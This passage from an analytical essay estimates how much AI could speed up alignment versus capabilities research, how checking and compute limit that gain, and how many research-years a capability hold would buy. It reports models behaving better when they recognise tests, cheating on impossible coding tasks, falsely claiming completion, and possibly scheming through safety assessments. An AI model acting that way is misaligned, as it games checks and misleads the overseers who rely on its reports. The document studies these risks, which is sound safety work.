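Capabilities areas average 6.4 and safety areas 5.2, so the forecaster expects most capabilities areas to reach a tenfold speedup first. The exception is work on the main training run, which needs enormous amounts of computing power.

Capabilities research's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. Clear feedback adds about 1.2 points to the gap, but the need for computing power takes away about 1.1, so the other factors account for most of it. The two averages would be equal if computing power had a weight of about 5.4 instead of 2.5. About half the gap comes from incentives and the risk of scheming, which depend on companies' choices and on how trustworthy AI turns out to be. Without those two factors, the gap falls from 1.2 to about 0.7.

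Adding up the scores also understates how much a single obstacle can matter. By Amdahl's law, a team that spends most of its time waiting for chips can't get ten times faster, however clear its feedback. If a capabilities researcher in the worked example spent 40% of the time on coding and only 10% on conceptual work, with everything else the same, the speedup would be 2.8 times, compared with 2.2 for the alignment researcher. But if a chip shortage meant that AI couldn't speed up the capabilities researcher's experiments at all, the speedup would fall to 2.0. These shares are also invented, but the example shows that either field could speed up more than the other.

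Readers of the forecast raised other objections:

- Capabilities research may need as much taste and creativity as safety research. One reader pointed to the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The forecaster agreed that the ranking would mean less if the next big advance came from a new approach.
- AI may not scheme at all, so it would be better to consider a world with scheming and one without it separately. The forecaster agreed, but found that removing this factor didn't change the conclusion.
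- As AI gets better at long tasks, measuring its capabilities will take longer, because a test of week-long work takes a long time to run. Capabilities researchers would need cheaper substitutes. Safety researchers already rely on substitutes, since nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI would take over if it could.

The third objection is the most interesting because it challenges the factor that most favours capabilities research. But it doesn't apply to all of that research. For example, a team making an existing model cheaper to run can measure its progress without long tests.

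*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) also argues that AI will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. Lermen writes that capabilities researchers have metrics, such as coding benchmarks, on which a model can't fake high performance. Alignment researchers want to measure honesty or willingness to accept correction, which are hard even to define. They also have to study models that can tell when they are being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview showed internal signs of recognising a test in 29% of test transcripts but mentioned it in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed that signal, the model behaved somewhat worse, so part of its good behaviour probably depended on knowing it was being tested.

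The difference is real, since a model can deliberately behave well during a safety test but can't solve a hard problem by pretending. But Lermen overstates how reliable capability scores are. One of his examples is SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which the best scores rose from around 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI found leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Carlsmith notes that models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks capabilities research relies on, so companies have strong commercial reasons to stop the cheating. Some of the solutions should help alignment researchers too.

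Lermen's claim that alignment mostly lacks metrics is fair for the field as a whole, though Anthropic's agents beat experienced researchers' ideas on failures that have benchmarks. Chen and colleagues caution that those results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Lermen's is a position paper with no new experiments, and the forecaster spent about a week on the rankings. Still, on every account, clear feedback gives capabilities research an advantage, and people running alignment projects can help offset it. The forecaster suggests building more models with known flaws to study, writing research proposals that agents can carry out, and giving safety teams a month with each new model before capabilities teams use it.

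### Why the comparison matters less during a hold

In a race, alignment research has to finish before capabilities research produces a system too dangerous to build without it. Suppose that alignment needs $A$ years of unassisted progress, that the dangerous system is $K$ years of unassisted progress away, and that AI multiplies the two speeds by $m_A$ and $m_C$. Alignment finishes first if

$$\frac{A}{m_A} < \frac{K}{m_C}.$$

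If the alignment work would take $A = 4$ years without AI and a dangerous system would take $K = 6$, the alignment work finishes first, and it still does if AI makes both fields 5 times faster. But if AI makes capabilities research 5 times faster and alignment research only 2.2 times faster, the dangerous system arrives after 1.2 years and the alignment work takes 1.8, so AI makes the outcome worse despite more than doubling the speed of alignment research. Capabilities research also improves the AI that does the research, so the capabilities speedup $m_C$ may keep rising over that period. Some of that improvement will also raise the alignment speedup $m_A$, but probably by less if the remaining alignment work is mostly conceptual.

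Under a capability hold, how fast capabilities research could have gone drops out of the inequality. The four years of alignment work still take 1.8 years, and that 2.2-fold speedup is then good news.

The comparison still matters because it affects how far behind alignment research is when the hold begins and how quickly capabilities research would catch up if the hold failed. It also matters for deciding what a hold should forbid. The forecaster expects AI to speed up agent scaffolding most, and alignment researchers would want better scaffolding to get more out of existing models. A hold that lets them build it would also let AI systems become more capable without new training.

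## How far do checking and computing power limit the gain?

The speedups estimated so far assume that AI's output is as good as it looks and that researchers have enough chips to test it. If people can't tell whether a result is right, or have to wait for experiments to finish, a huge increase in AI labour could speed up progress only slightly. The difficulty of checking results probably holds back alignment research more than capabilities research, while a shortage of computing power may hold back capabilities research more.

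### A conclusion that nobody can test

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each AI model helps people align the next. For each new model, people and AI together produce an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the model isn't scheming. If the probability is high enough, the developer releases the model. People hand over more of the work at each step. For the plan to work, the first model must not be scheming, and each new model must be close enough in ability to the last for the research to keep up.

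The assessment has to be well calibrated as well as reassuring. If researchers judge a hundred models to be each 99% likely to be safe, about 99 of them should be. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail catastrophically even if no misaligned assistant deliberately sabotages the research. They worry about research that looks convincing but contains mistakes nobody has noticed. They set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, because the developer would then know there was a problem.

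They think such mistakes are likely because the assessment depends on fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. One is deciding how far results from honesty tests, or from experiments on weaker models that researchers deliberately made to misbehave, apply to a powerful model. Another is combining many pieces of evidence whose errors may be related.

Scientists often misjudge evidence, but later work usually corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds. In alignment, a mistake could be discovered only when a dangerous model is released. This concern applies most to the final assessment, because researchers can safely repeat most of the smaller studies that go into it and may find errors in them long before a release.

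### How sound papers can add up to a wrong answer

Some errors affect a single piece of research. If people train an AI on their own flawed judgements, it will learn the flaws, and reviewers with the same blind spots will tend to miss its mistakes. Models already claim successes they haven't had. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, so these figures don't measure how often reviewers would miss false results.

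Other errors appear only when someone combines the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make a strong case. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading.

A made-up example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that researchers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and that a scheming model is half as likely as a safe one to pass each paper's test. If the tests are independent, ten passes cut the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test as easily as a safe one. The odds of scheming after ten passes are then

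$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\left(0.9\times\frac{1}{2^{10}}+0.1\right)\approx 0.025,$$

which is a probability of about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. A thousand more papers that relied on the same theory would barely lower it, and one good study of the theory itself could be worth more than all of them. Extra AI labour may therefore add little to what people know about a model's safety unless some of it goes into questioning the assumptions that the rest of the research shares.

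These shared assumptions can be hard to find because reviewers have biases in common, and so do copies of one model. A new model may gain an ability that many earlier studies assumed models lacked, which would undermine all of those studies at once. Researchers could ask an AI to pick out a few key papers for people to combine, but then they would have to trust its choice.

### Why people may miss AI's mistakes

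Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI's mistakes in alignment research may be harder to catch than people's. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they don't. AI also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Copies of the same model are likely to make the same errors, and they can produce so much work that reviewers rush. Finally, a way to align superintelligence might rest on arguments that people can't follow. This last problem matters least for near-human assistants, since experts should be able to follow most of their work.

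By Amdahl's law, if properly checking a study takes people a tenth as long as carrying it out, a field in which people check every study can go at most 10 times faster. Reviewers could check only a sample, but they would then have to rely on some work that nobody had read closely.

Developers of research agents often don't release what a reviewer would need. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out some part of scientific research by themselves. Of these, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method of checking whether a finding was new. The systems were all public and few were built for alignment, and an AI company could keep much better records for its own staff. Still, the results suggest that people have put more effort into producing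 research with AI than into making it easy to check.

### Training AI for work that people can't judge

Developers can't rely on iteration to fix the final assessment, so Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers have to train AI to do the hard-to-judge tasks well the first time. Neither of the two methods they consider for this is ready.

The first is **generalisation**, in which developers train a model on related tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests when they want it to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model will learn to predict bad tests. Developers also can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless they have some way to judge the experiments the model designs. Models have become good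 at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people are fairly good at judging writing and can train models on it directly. To trust generalisation on harder tasks, researchers would need either a much better theory of how it works or a better way to evaluate the results.

The second is **scalable oversight**, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Many versions split a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for instance, AIs narrow their disagreement to one point that a person can settle. But some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about an ordinary one. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Combining the answers is also difficult. Debate was designed for arguments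 whose conclusion follows if every step is true, while a safety assessment combines many related probabilities.

One of their suggestions is to have an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies. Another AI would try to predict the original findings from the new studies alone, and the agent would score higher the more accurate those predictions were. People would then have less to check and fewer related results to combine. The proposal is still only an idea, and the agent would score higher if its studies reproduced the mistakes in the original research.

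### Judging the work and judging the worker

Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study its contents or find out who wrote it and how. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and most real decisions use some of both. Researchers usually have good reason to believe that a colleague was trying to get a paper right. They have less evidence of this kind about AI, so they have to check its output more carefully.

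People can test how a model behaves when they can check its answers, and they can study what happens inside it. Both kinds of evidence help to predict whether it will behave the same way when they can't check. This approach has the same generalisation problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, but it gives people more evidence than the finished research alone.

Carlsmith also thinks that some critics set the bar too high. An alignment MVP only has to match the best human experts, and people have practice judging work of that standard. If they couldn't recognise good alignment research, they would struggle to solve the problem without AI too. This doesn't fully answer Bowkis and colleagues, who accept that human research contains errors but argue that AI's errors may be worse. Carlsmith also notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it can be hard to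 tell whether an AI matches the best humans.

His strongest point is that people can check much useful work against results. Ding and colleagues give examples from other fields, such as FunSearch, which produced new mathematics by having a language model propose programs and an automatic test keep only the ones that worked. Formal proofs are even easier to trust, because a program can verify every step. In contrast, in tests of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it acted as its own judge.

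Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science. He also expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluating AI's work in biology and other sciences, which should produce methods that alignment researchers can use. But those methods might arrive too late if AI research speeds up before the rest of science does.

Carlsmith suggests that AI could continue its research while people check the work and step in when they find a problem. Checking would then not delay the experiments, but people would still have to finish it before they could rely on the conclusions. Checking therefore seems likely to slow the final judgement about a model's safety more than the everyday research.

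### Does AI labour replace human understanding or depend on it?

Two simple models lead to very different views of how much checking matters. Let $A$ be the amount of AI labour, measured in multiples of the whole human field today. Let $U$ be how well the people in the field understand the research, with today's level equal to 1. In the additive model, human and AI work add up, so the value of the research is

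$$V = U + A.$$

In the multiplicative model, human understanding scales what the AI's work is worth:

$$V = U(1 + A).$$

If AI supplies 99 times as much labour as people and their understanding stays the same, both models give a hundredfold gain. If people lose track of the research and their understanding halves, the additive model gives 99.5 and the multiplicative one gives 50. If their understanding doubles, the figures are 101 and 200. If the additive model is right, a developer should run as much AI as possible and needn't worry much about whether people can keep up. Under the multiplicative model, doubling people's understanding raises the gain about as much as doubling the AI labour.

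Nobody has measured which model fits alignment research, and the answer probably depends on the task. Anthropic's August agents did no better with human ideas than without them, which fits the additive model, though the agents had a score to guide them. In Li and colleagues' test, a few sentences from an expert made an agent's benchmark much harder, which fits the multiplicative model. The additive model should become more accurate as AI takes over more kinds of work. But as long as people have to decide whether to trust the results, their understanding will affect how much the research is worth to them.

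*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a case between the two, in which AI can help with only some parts of research, perhaps because it lacks research taste. Adding more AI without more people then brings smaller and smaller gains. The paper is about AI research in general, but the same would apply to an alignment team with a handful of people directing thousands of agents.

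### What more labour is worth when computing power stays fixed

Even if people could check everything instantly, researchers would still need chips to run experiments. Economists study problems like this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. A simple one for research is

$$Y = K^{0.5}L^{0.5},$$

where $Y$ is the speed of progress, $K$ is computing power and $L$ is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. With 100 times the labour and the same computing power, progress is $100^{0.5}$, or 10 times, as fast. It would take 10,000 times the labour to make it 100 times as fast.

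In this formula, enough labour can always make up for a lack of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a more general version that allows for a hard limit:

$$Y = \left[0.5K^{\rho} + 0.5L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

The parameter $\rho$ describes how well labour can substitute for computing power. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the simple one. When $\rho$ is negative, progress can't exceed some maximum, however much labour a company adds.

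| $\rho$ | Speedup from 100 times the labour | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | None |
| -0.2 | 6 | 32 |
| -0.4 | 4 | 6 |
| -1 | 2 | 2 |

Economists' estimates for other industries run from about -1.2 to -0.15, which would limit the speedup to somewhere between 2 and 100 times. Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker limit in AI research:

- The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about 2, and full automation would change it by a factor of hundreds or thousands.
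- They cover more workers, but not smarter or faster ones.
- Better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips.
- The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so companies have been able to run fewer experiments close to that size. Algorithms kept improving anyway.
- A company can choose the kinds of research that need the fewest chips.

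Forethought's best guess is that $\rho$ lies between -0.2 and 0, so 100 times the labour would make progress 6 to 10 times as fast. The guess is partly circular because it relies on a judgement that a maximum speedup below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is doubtful. The evidence from past training runs is better, though it shows only that a shortage of large experiments hasn't stopped progress so far.

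### What researchers and data suggest

The five AI researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* mostly named the time it takes to run experiments as the main limit. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Their estimates of the gain from using chips better varied widely, from 5% to 5 times for eliminating every bug, and from almost nothing to as much as 100 times for allocating people and chips better. One expected ten years of normal progress to take four or five years with 900 times the labour, while another expected sixty years of progress to take three.

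With $\rho$ at -0.2, the formula gives a speedup of about 10 from 900 times the labour, which matches what Davidson and Houlden derived from these interviews for AI software. The match isn't strong support for that value of $\rho$, because the average hides such large disagreements. The interviews also date from March 2024, and the interviewers thought their sample best represented people who expected fast progress.

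Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They assumed that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms had both been tripling each year, so efficiency had grown in proportion to effort. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents appeared, and think this percentage has been rising.

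This rough calculation depends on engineers' reports of their own gains and is about capabilities research, but it shows how a large speedup for individual engineers can coexist with a feedback loop that fades out. The loop would weaken if research ran short of human labour, data or chips. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that they didn't find the evidence for any of these shortages overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

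There is little direct evidence of how well labour substitutes for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies could give randomly chosen teams more labour or more chips and compare the results. An easier option would be to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. An alignment team could ask its own managers, and the answers would be more useful than estimates from other industries.

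### A company with slower researchers

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, offers a thought experiment for people who think limited computing power would leave little room for a speedup. It imagines three AI companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers and one year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none better than the median at a leading AI company, and one week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000, all about as good as the best in the world, and 50 years. The 50 years represent AI researchers thinking 50 times as fast as people.

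SlowCorp would surely get much less done than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. Since AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, he expects AutomatedCorp to be at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks AutomatedCorp would gain little needs to explain why SlowCorp would fall so far behind NormalCorp when the gap between them is no larger.

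Greenblatt and Lifland tried to make the two steps comparable, assuming that extra staff help less as a company grows. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many people as NormalCorp, which has only 5 times as many as SlowCorp, but under their assumptions both increases are worth a factor of about 3.

The production function is one possible explanation for an unequal effect. If $\rho$ is -0.4, a company with 100 times the labour goes 4 times as fast, but a company with a hundredth of the labour goes 26 times slower. One could therefore expect SlowCorp to do terribly and AutomatedCorp to do only somewhat better than normal, but only if today's companies happen to be near the point where more labour stops helping much. Greenblatt doubts that they are, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and he sees no reason why the present balance should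 be special. Slower aliens with the same number of chips could use the same argument to predict little gain from becoming as fast as people, and they would be wrong.

This is a good reason not to be confident in a low limit, but it doesn't establish a high one. The comparison probably also exaggerates SlowCorp's loss. A company that had always had slow staff would have organised its work around them, for example by automating routine experiments much earlier, so it would lose less than one that suddenly became slow. People who judge the gain from automation by imagining a sudden slowdown may therefore overestimate it, at least until AutomatedCorp has had time to reorganise too.

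### Does alignment research need less computing power?

Much alignment research uses fewer chips than developing a new frontier model. The interviewed researchers said that small experiments are usually limited more by the time it takes to write the code than by the time it takes to run it. One thought that fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model, is limited more by talent than by computing power, and that AI could quickly find better prompts and software for using existing models. Alignment researchers do a lot of this kind of work. In Anthropic's August study, each method took about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

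The production function above gives computing power and labour equal weight. If computing power had a weight of 0.2 instead, 100 times the labour would bring a 40-fold speedup with $\rho$ at 0 and a 16-fold speedup with $\rho$ at -0.4, compared with 10-fold and 4-fold with equal weights. The 0.2 is only an example, since nobody has estimated the weight for alignment research. For theory it might be close to zero, though human understanding would then become the scarce input.

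Alignment research may need more computing power as it gets closer to the models that people worry about, partly because methods don't always work the same way at different scales. One interviewee suggested that training on human feedback might do nothing for a small, old model like GPT-2, even though it works well on larger ones. Carlsmith notes that if ordinary pre-training (the main training run) produced scheming models, researchers might have to try many different forms of it, which would quickly become expensive. Running the AI researchers also takes chips, and Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp would use a fifth of its computing power for this.

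The research that needs the fewest chips is often the hardest to check. Conceptual work needs almost none, but people have little to test it against. Experiments on large models give better evidence but need far more chips. Formal proofs and experiments on small models come closest to avoiding both problems, so more AI labour should speed them up the most. However, someone still has to judge whether their results apply to a large model, and Bowkis and colleagues think people are least reliable on that kind of question.

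## How much alignment research would a capability hold buy?

A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

$$R = m \times T \times e.$$

Here $R$ is the number of research-years gained, $m$ is the progress multiplier, $T$ is the length of the hold in years, and $e$ is alignment effort relative to today's. A research-year is the progress the field would make in one calendar year without AI help. A two-year hold with a progress multiplier of 5 and 1.5 times today's effort would yield 2 × 5 × 1.5 = 15 research-years.

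An error in any factor changes the answer in proportion. Planners who expect a speedup of 10 and a ten-year hold are counting on 100 research-years. If the true speedup is 2, they will get 20, and would need a 50-year hold to get 100. Errors in different factors also multiply. If each of the three factors is typically 2x too high or too low, and the errors are unrelated, the product will typically be off by about 3.3x. If all three are off by 2x in the same direction, it will be off by 8x.

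The speedup is the least certain factor. If AI speeds up alignment research as much as METR estimates it speeds up AI research at Anthropic, a one-year hold today would yield about 1.7 research-years. During the hold, better tools built around existing models would raise the speedup, but it would fall if the remaining problems were ones AI is bad at.

The length of a hold matters partly because it determines how long researchers can use each AI system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers move twice as fast, each system helps safety research for half as long, so less safety progress has built up by the time AI reaches any given level. With a model that triples their pace, researchers do 3 years' worth of work if it stays the best available for a year, but only 1.5 if a successor replaces it after six months. The loss may be larger, since researchers need time to learn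 what each model is good for.

A hold could be partial. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, described a pause as one end of a range. By default, she expects almost all AI labour to go into making more and better AI. A complete stop would cut that share to zero, and developers could choose anything in between. If AI were about to go from automating AI research to being vastly superior to people within a year, she would want to stretch that year to ten or more, with capabilities rising slowly throughout. If AI sped up alignment research by a constant factor, ten years would yield ten times as much research as one. But both the speedup and the danger would grow as AI improved.

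### Trading speed against risk

Thomas Kwa illustrated this trade-off with a late pause in which safety temporarily gets more than half of all resources. He imagined three increasingly capable AI systems and gave each a yearly existential risk, meaning the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe such as human extinction. The first three columns below are his, and the others follow from them.

| System | Speedup | Existential risk per year | Research-years per percentage point of risk | Time for 100 research-years | Total risk |
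|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least capable | 10 | 0.2% | 50 | 10 years | 2% |
| Middle | 20 | 1% | 20 | 5 years | 4.9% |
| Most capable | 40 | 5% | 8 | 2.5 years | 12% |

Dividing the speedup by the yearly risk gives the research each system yields per percentage point of risk. A yearly risk $r$ adds up over $T$ years to $1-(1-r)^T$, so 5% a year for 2.5 years comes to 12%.

Each step up in capability doubles the speed of research and multiplies the yearly risk by five. If the hold can last ten years, researchers should therefore use the least capable system, which would do the same work as the most capable one with a sixth of the risk. In a 2.5-year hold, the least capable system would complete only 25 research-years and the middle one 50, so the people in charge would have to choose between leaving the work unfinished and using the most capable system, with a 12% chance of catastrophe.

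Waiting also has risks that don't depend on which AI the researchers use. A rival might break the agreement, or steal a model and race ahead with it. If such dangers add 0.6% a year, the total risk is roughly 8% with either the least capable system (10 years at 0.8%) or the middle one (5 years at 1.6%). Above 0.6% a year, the middle system becomes the safer choice, and above about 3%, the most capable one does. How long a hold should last therefore depends on how stable it is.

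The most capable system looks worse if AI can't speed up some of the work. Suppose that 2 of the 100 research-years consist of reading, arguing and deciding that people have to do at their own pace. The least capable system then needs 11.8 years instead of 10, and the most capable needs about 4.5 instead of 2.5. If the AI keeps running all that time, the total risk rises from 2% to 2.3% for the least capable system and from 12% to 20% for the most capable.

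All of Kwa's inputs are guesses about what such a situation might look like. Slower systems do better in his estimates only because he assumes that risk grows faster than speed. If doubling the speed just doubled the risk, every system would produce the same amount of research per percentage point of risk, and the most capable would be the best choice because it finishes first. Kwa also sees great value in making AI faster without making it more dangerous, perhaps with training data specific to alignment. If that doubled the speed of the least capable system, the 100 research-years would take five years and carry a risk of 1%.

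### Research that lowers the risk as it goes

Kwa's yearly risks stay constant throughout the hold, even though the research is meant to reduce them. Gan's economic model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes this reduction. In it, running an AI system carries some risk every month, and training a stronger one adds more. A hold avoids the risk of training stronger systems, but the risk of running existing ones continues. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both risks for all later systems.

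Gan's calculation starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The example gives a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during an 18-month period, which starts when AI can do all coding and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work. In the example, the chance falls to about 40% if outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start of the period, with safety research continuing at its usual level, would achieve the same reduction. For that to be true, each month of research during the pause would have to remove 8.3% of all later risk.

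The calculation uses cumulative hazard, a measure of risk that adds up over time. A cumulative hazard of $H$ gives a probability of $1-e^{-H}$, so a 75% chance corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. Twelve months of research cut this to 0.493, and running the existing AI during the pause adds 0.018. The total of 0.511 gives a 40% chance.

In the same calculation, a two-year pause leaves an 18% chance of catastrophe and a three-year pause leaves 8%. The first year removes 35 percentage points, the second 22 and the third 10. Later years remove less because there is less risk left, although each month of research is as productive as the last. If the research is only half as productive, a one-year pause leaves a 57% chance, and getting down to 40% takes a little over two years.

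Gan points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. The 8.3% comes from a judgement about how much a policy would help and Gan's assumption that a pause would help as much. The model can therefore show what those beliefs imply about longer or shorter holds, but not whether they are right.

### How much effort alignment gets

A hold frees the computing power and staff that capabilities research would have used, so it can raise $e$ as well as $T$. How much it raises $e$ depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Gan's scenario has a developer that gives 50% of its computing power to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If $s$ is the share that goes to safety, safety knowledge grows at a rate, relative to today, of

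$$y = 0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}.$$

Half of today's learning needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from studying models the developer has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power given to safety. If a hold moves all the capabilities computing to safety, safety's share rises from 5% to 55%, an 11-fold increase, but learning becomes only 2.16 times as fast. Even if safety received all the computing power, including what now serves customers, learning would be only 2.74 times as fast. Using 11 for $e$ in the product formula would therefore overestimate the research by a factor of five.

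The gain is still worth having. Gan calculates that a one-year pause would leave about a 15% chance of catastrophe if the freed computing power moved to safety, compared with 40% if it didn't.

A developer could also do more alignment research without a hold by taking computing power from customers. Gan (2026) estimated in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that this could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying capabilities. Customers would lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months.

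OpenAI promised in 2023 to give safety research 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Bengio and colleagues, whom Gan cites, called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, which would be about 18% of all computing power in Gan's scenario. Under Gan's formula, safety research would be about 1.5 times as fast if a developer gave it either share.

The square root in the formula is an assumption, but there are good reasons to expect diminishing returns. Researchers usually start with the most promising projects, and new staff need direction from experienced researchers, who are in short supply.

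Cotra was more worried that the effort would hardly rise. She told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to use AI more and more in their safety work, but had given no figures for how much of their AI or human labour would go to safety once AI was rapidly accelerating AI research. She thought the most likely reason for the plan to fail was that companies under pressure from competitors would not redirect enough labour. For example, a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them to safety.

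Moving half of those workers to safety would multiply the safety workforce by 500. If progress grows with the 0.3 power of the number of parallel workers, as Davidson and Houlden assumed for AI research, safety research would go about 6.5 times as fast, which is equivalent to making the hold 6.5 times as long.

A company that had planned for 100 would struggle to make that change overnight, and Cotra would prefer it to raise the share steadily as AI improves. She would also like companies to report the split, if they could do so without creating bad incentives. A legal requirement would be hard to enforce, because someone has to decide what counts as safety research and she doubts regulators have the technical depth to do so. An agreement among companies might break antitrust law.

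On 30 November 2026, after that interview, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reported that it would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors.

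These figures count people, many of whom will work on security, and don't show what share of Anthropic's AI labour goes to alignment. The delay is also more limited than a capability hold, since it applies to one training run. If alignment research at Anthropic goes 1.7 times as fast with AI, six weeks of it equals about ten weeks of unassisted research, before counting the extra staff. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay when a few months often separate the leading American companies.

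### How much research does alignment need?

Nobody knows how many research-years it would take to solve alignment, or even whether that is a sensible way to measure the task. A forum writer who condensed Greenblatt's case for handing work over to AI early considered a scenario in which a responsible company has a rival about three months away from a runaway improvement in AI software. To deal with the rival, the company has to build extremely powerful AI safely, which might require breakthroughs in machine learning, philosophy and the theory of agency. The writer suggested that this would take 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress, so AI would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as today's researchers to finish in three months.

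The writer considered this possible because AI might think 50 times as fast as people, gain another factor of 3 by working around the clock, and gain a factor of 10 to 20 from growing the workforce from 1,000 to 100,000. The product is 1,500 to 3,000. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents of 0.5 for speed and 0.3 for numbers, the same workforce would be about 49 times as fast. Purely conceptual work might gain more, since it needs few experiments.

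The need to check AI's work also limits the speedup. The writer guessed that people who checked it, even with AI's help, could get a tenfold speedup but not a hundredfold one. To go faster, the company would have to defer to AI on most research and strategic questions without waiting for people to check the answers. This is safe only if the AI isn't scheming, so the writer favoured handing over to weaker systems, which are less able to hide bad intentions from tests. If the company delays handing over for too long, its AI may no longer be fast enough to finish the research before the rival catches up. The company would then have to use part of its remaining lead to train a stronger system.

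A long hold removes most of that pressure. Doing 25 to 125 research-years of work in ten years requires a speedup of only 2.5 to 12.5, which is roughly what the writer thought possible with people checking. Kwa's least capable system would take between 2.5 and 12.5 years, at a total risk of 0.5% to 2.5%. With a speedup of 1.7, the same work would take 15 to 74 years, so a hold that relied on today's assistants might have to last for decades. The writer did not explain where the estimate of 25 to 125 research-years came from, and warned that the whole argument depends on unknown parameters.

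In Gan's scenario, the most capable system would carry about 57 times the monthly risk that the example regulator allows if there were no safety knowledge, so research has to halve the risk almost six times. The regulator has 30 months to do this, the 18 that development would take anyway plus the 12 that a rival would need to catch up. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17 months in total. If the research is half as productive, it takes 34 months and misses the deadline.

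### The slowest necessary part

The product formula treats alignment research as one quantity with one speed. But alignment may require several lines of work, all of which must be finished before the hold can safely end. Suppose that without AI, the experiments would take 20 years, interpretability 10 and conceptual work 6. If different people did them at the same time, the whole programme would take 20 years.

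Now suppose that AI makes the experiments 20 times faster, interpretability 10 times faster and conceptual work 2 times faster. They then take 1 year, 1 year and 3 years, so the programme takes 3 years, a speedup of 6.7. The conceptual work, which was the shortest task without AI, now determines when the hold can end, so speeding up the experiments further would not help. A one-year hold would be long enough to finish the experiments and interpretability but would leave two-thirds of the conceptual work undone.

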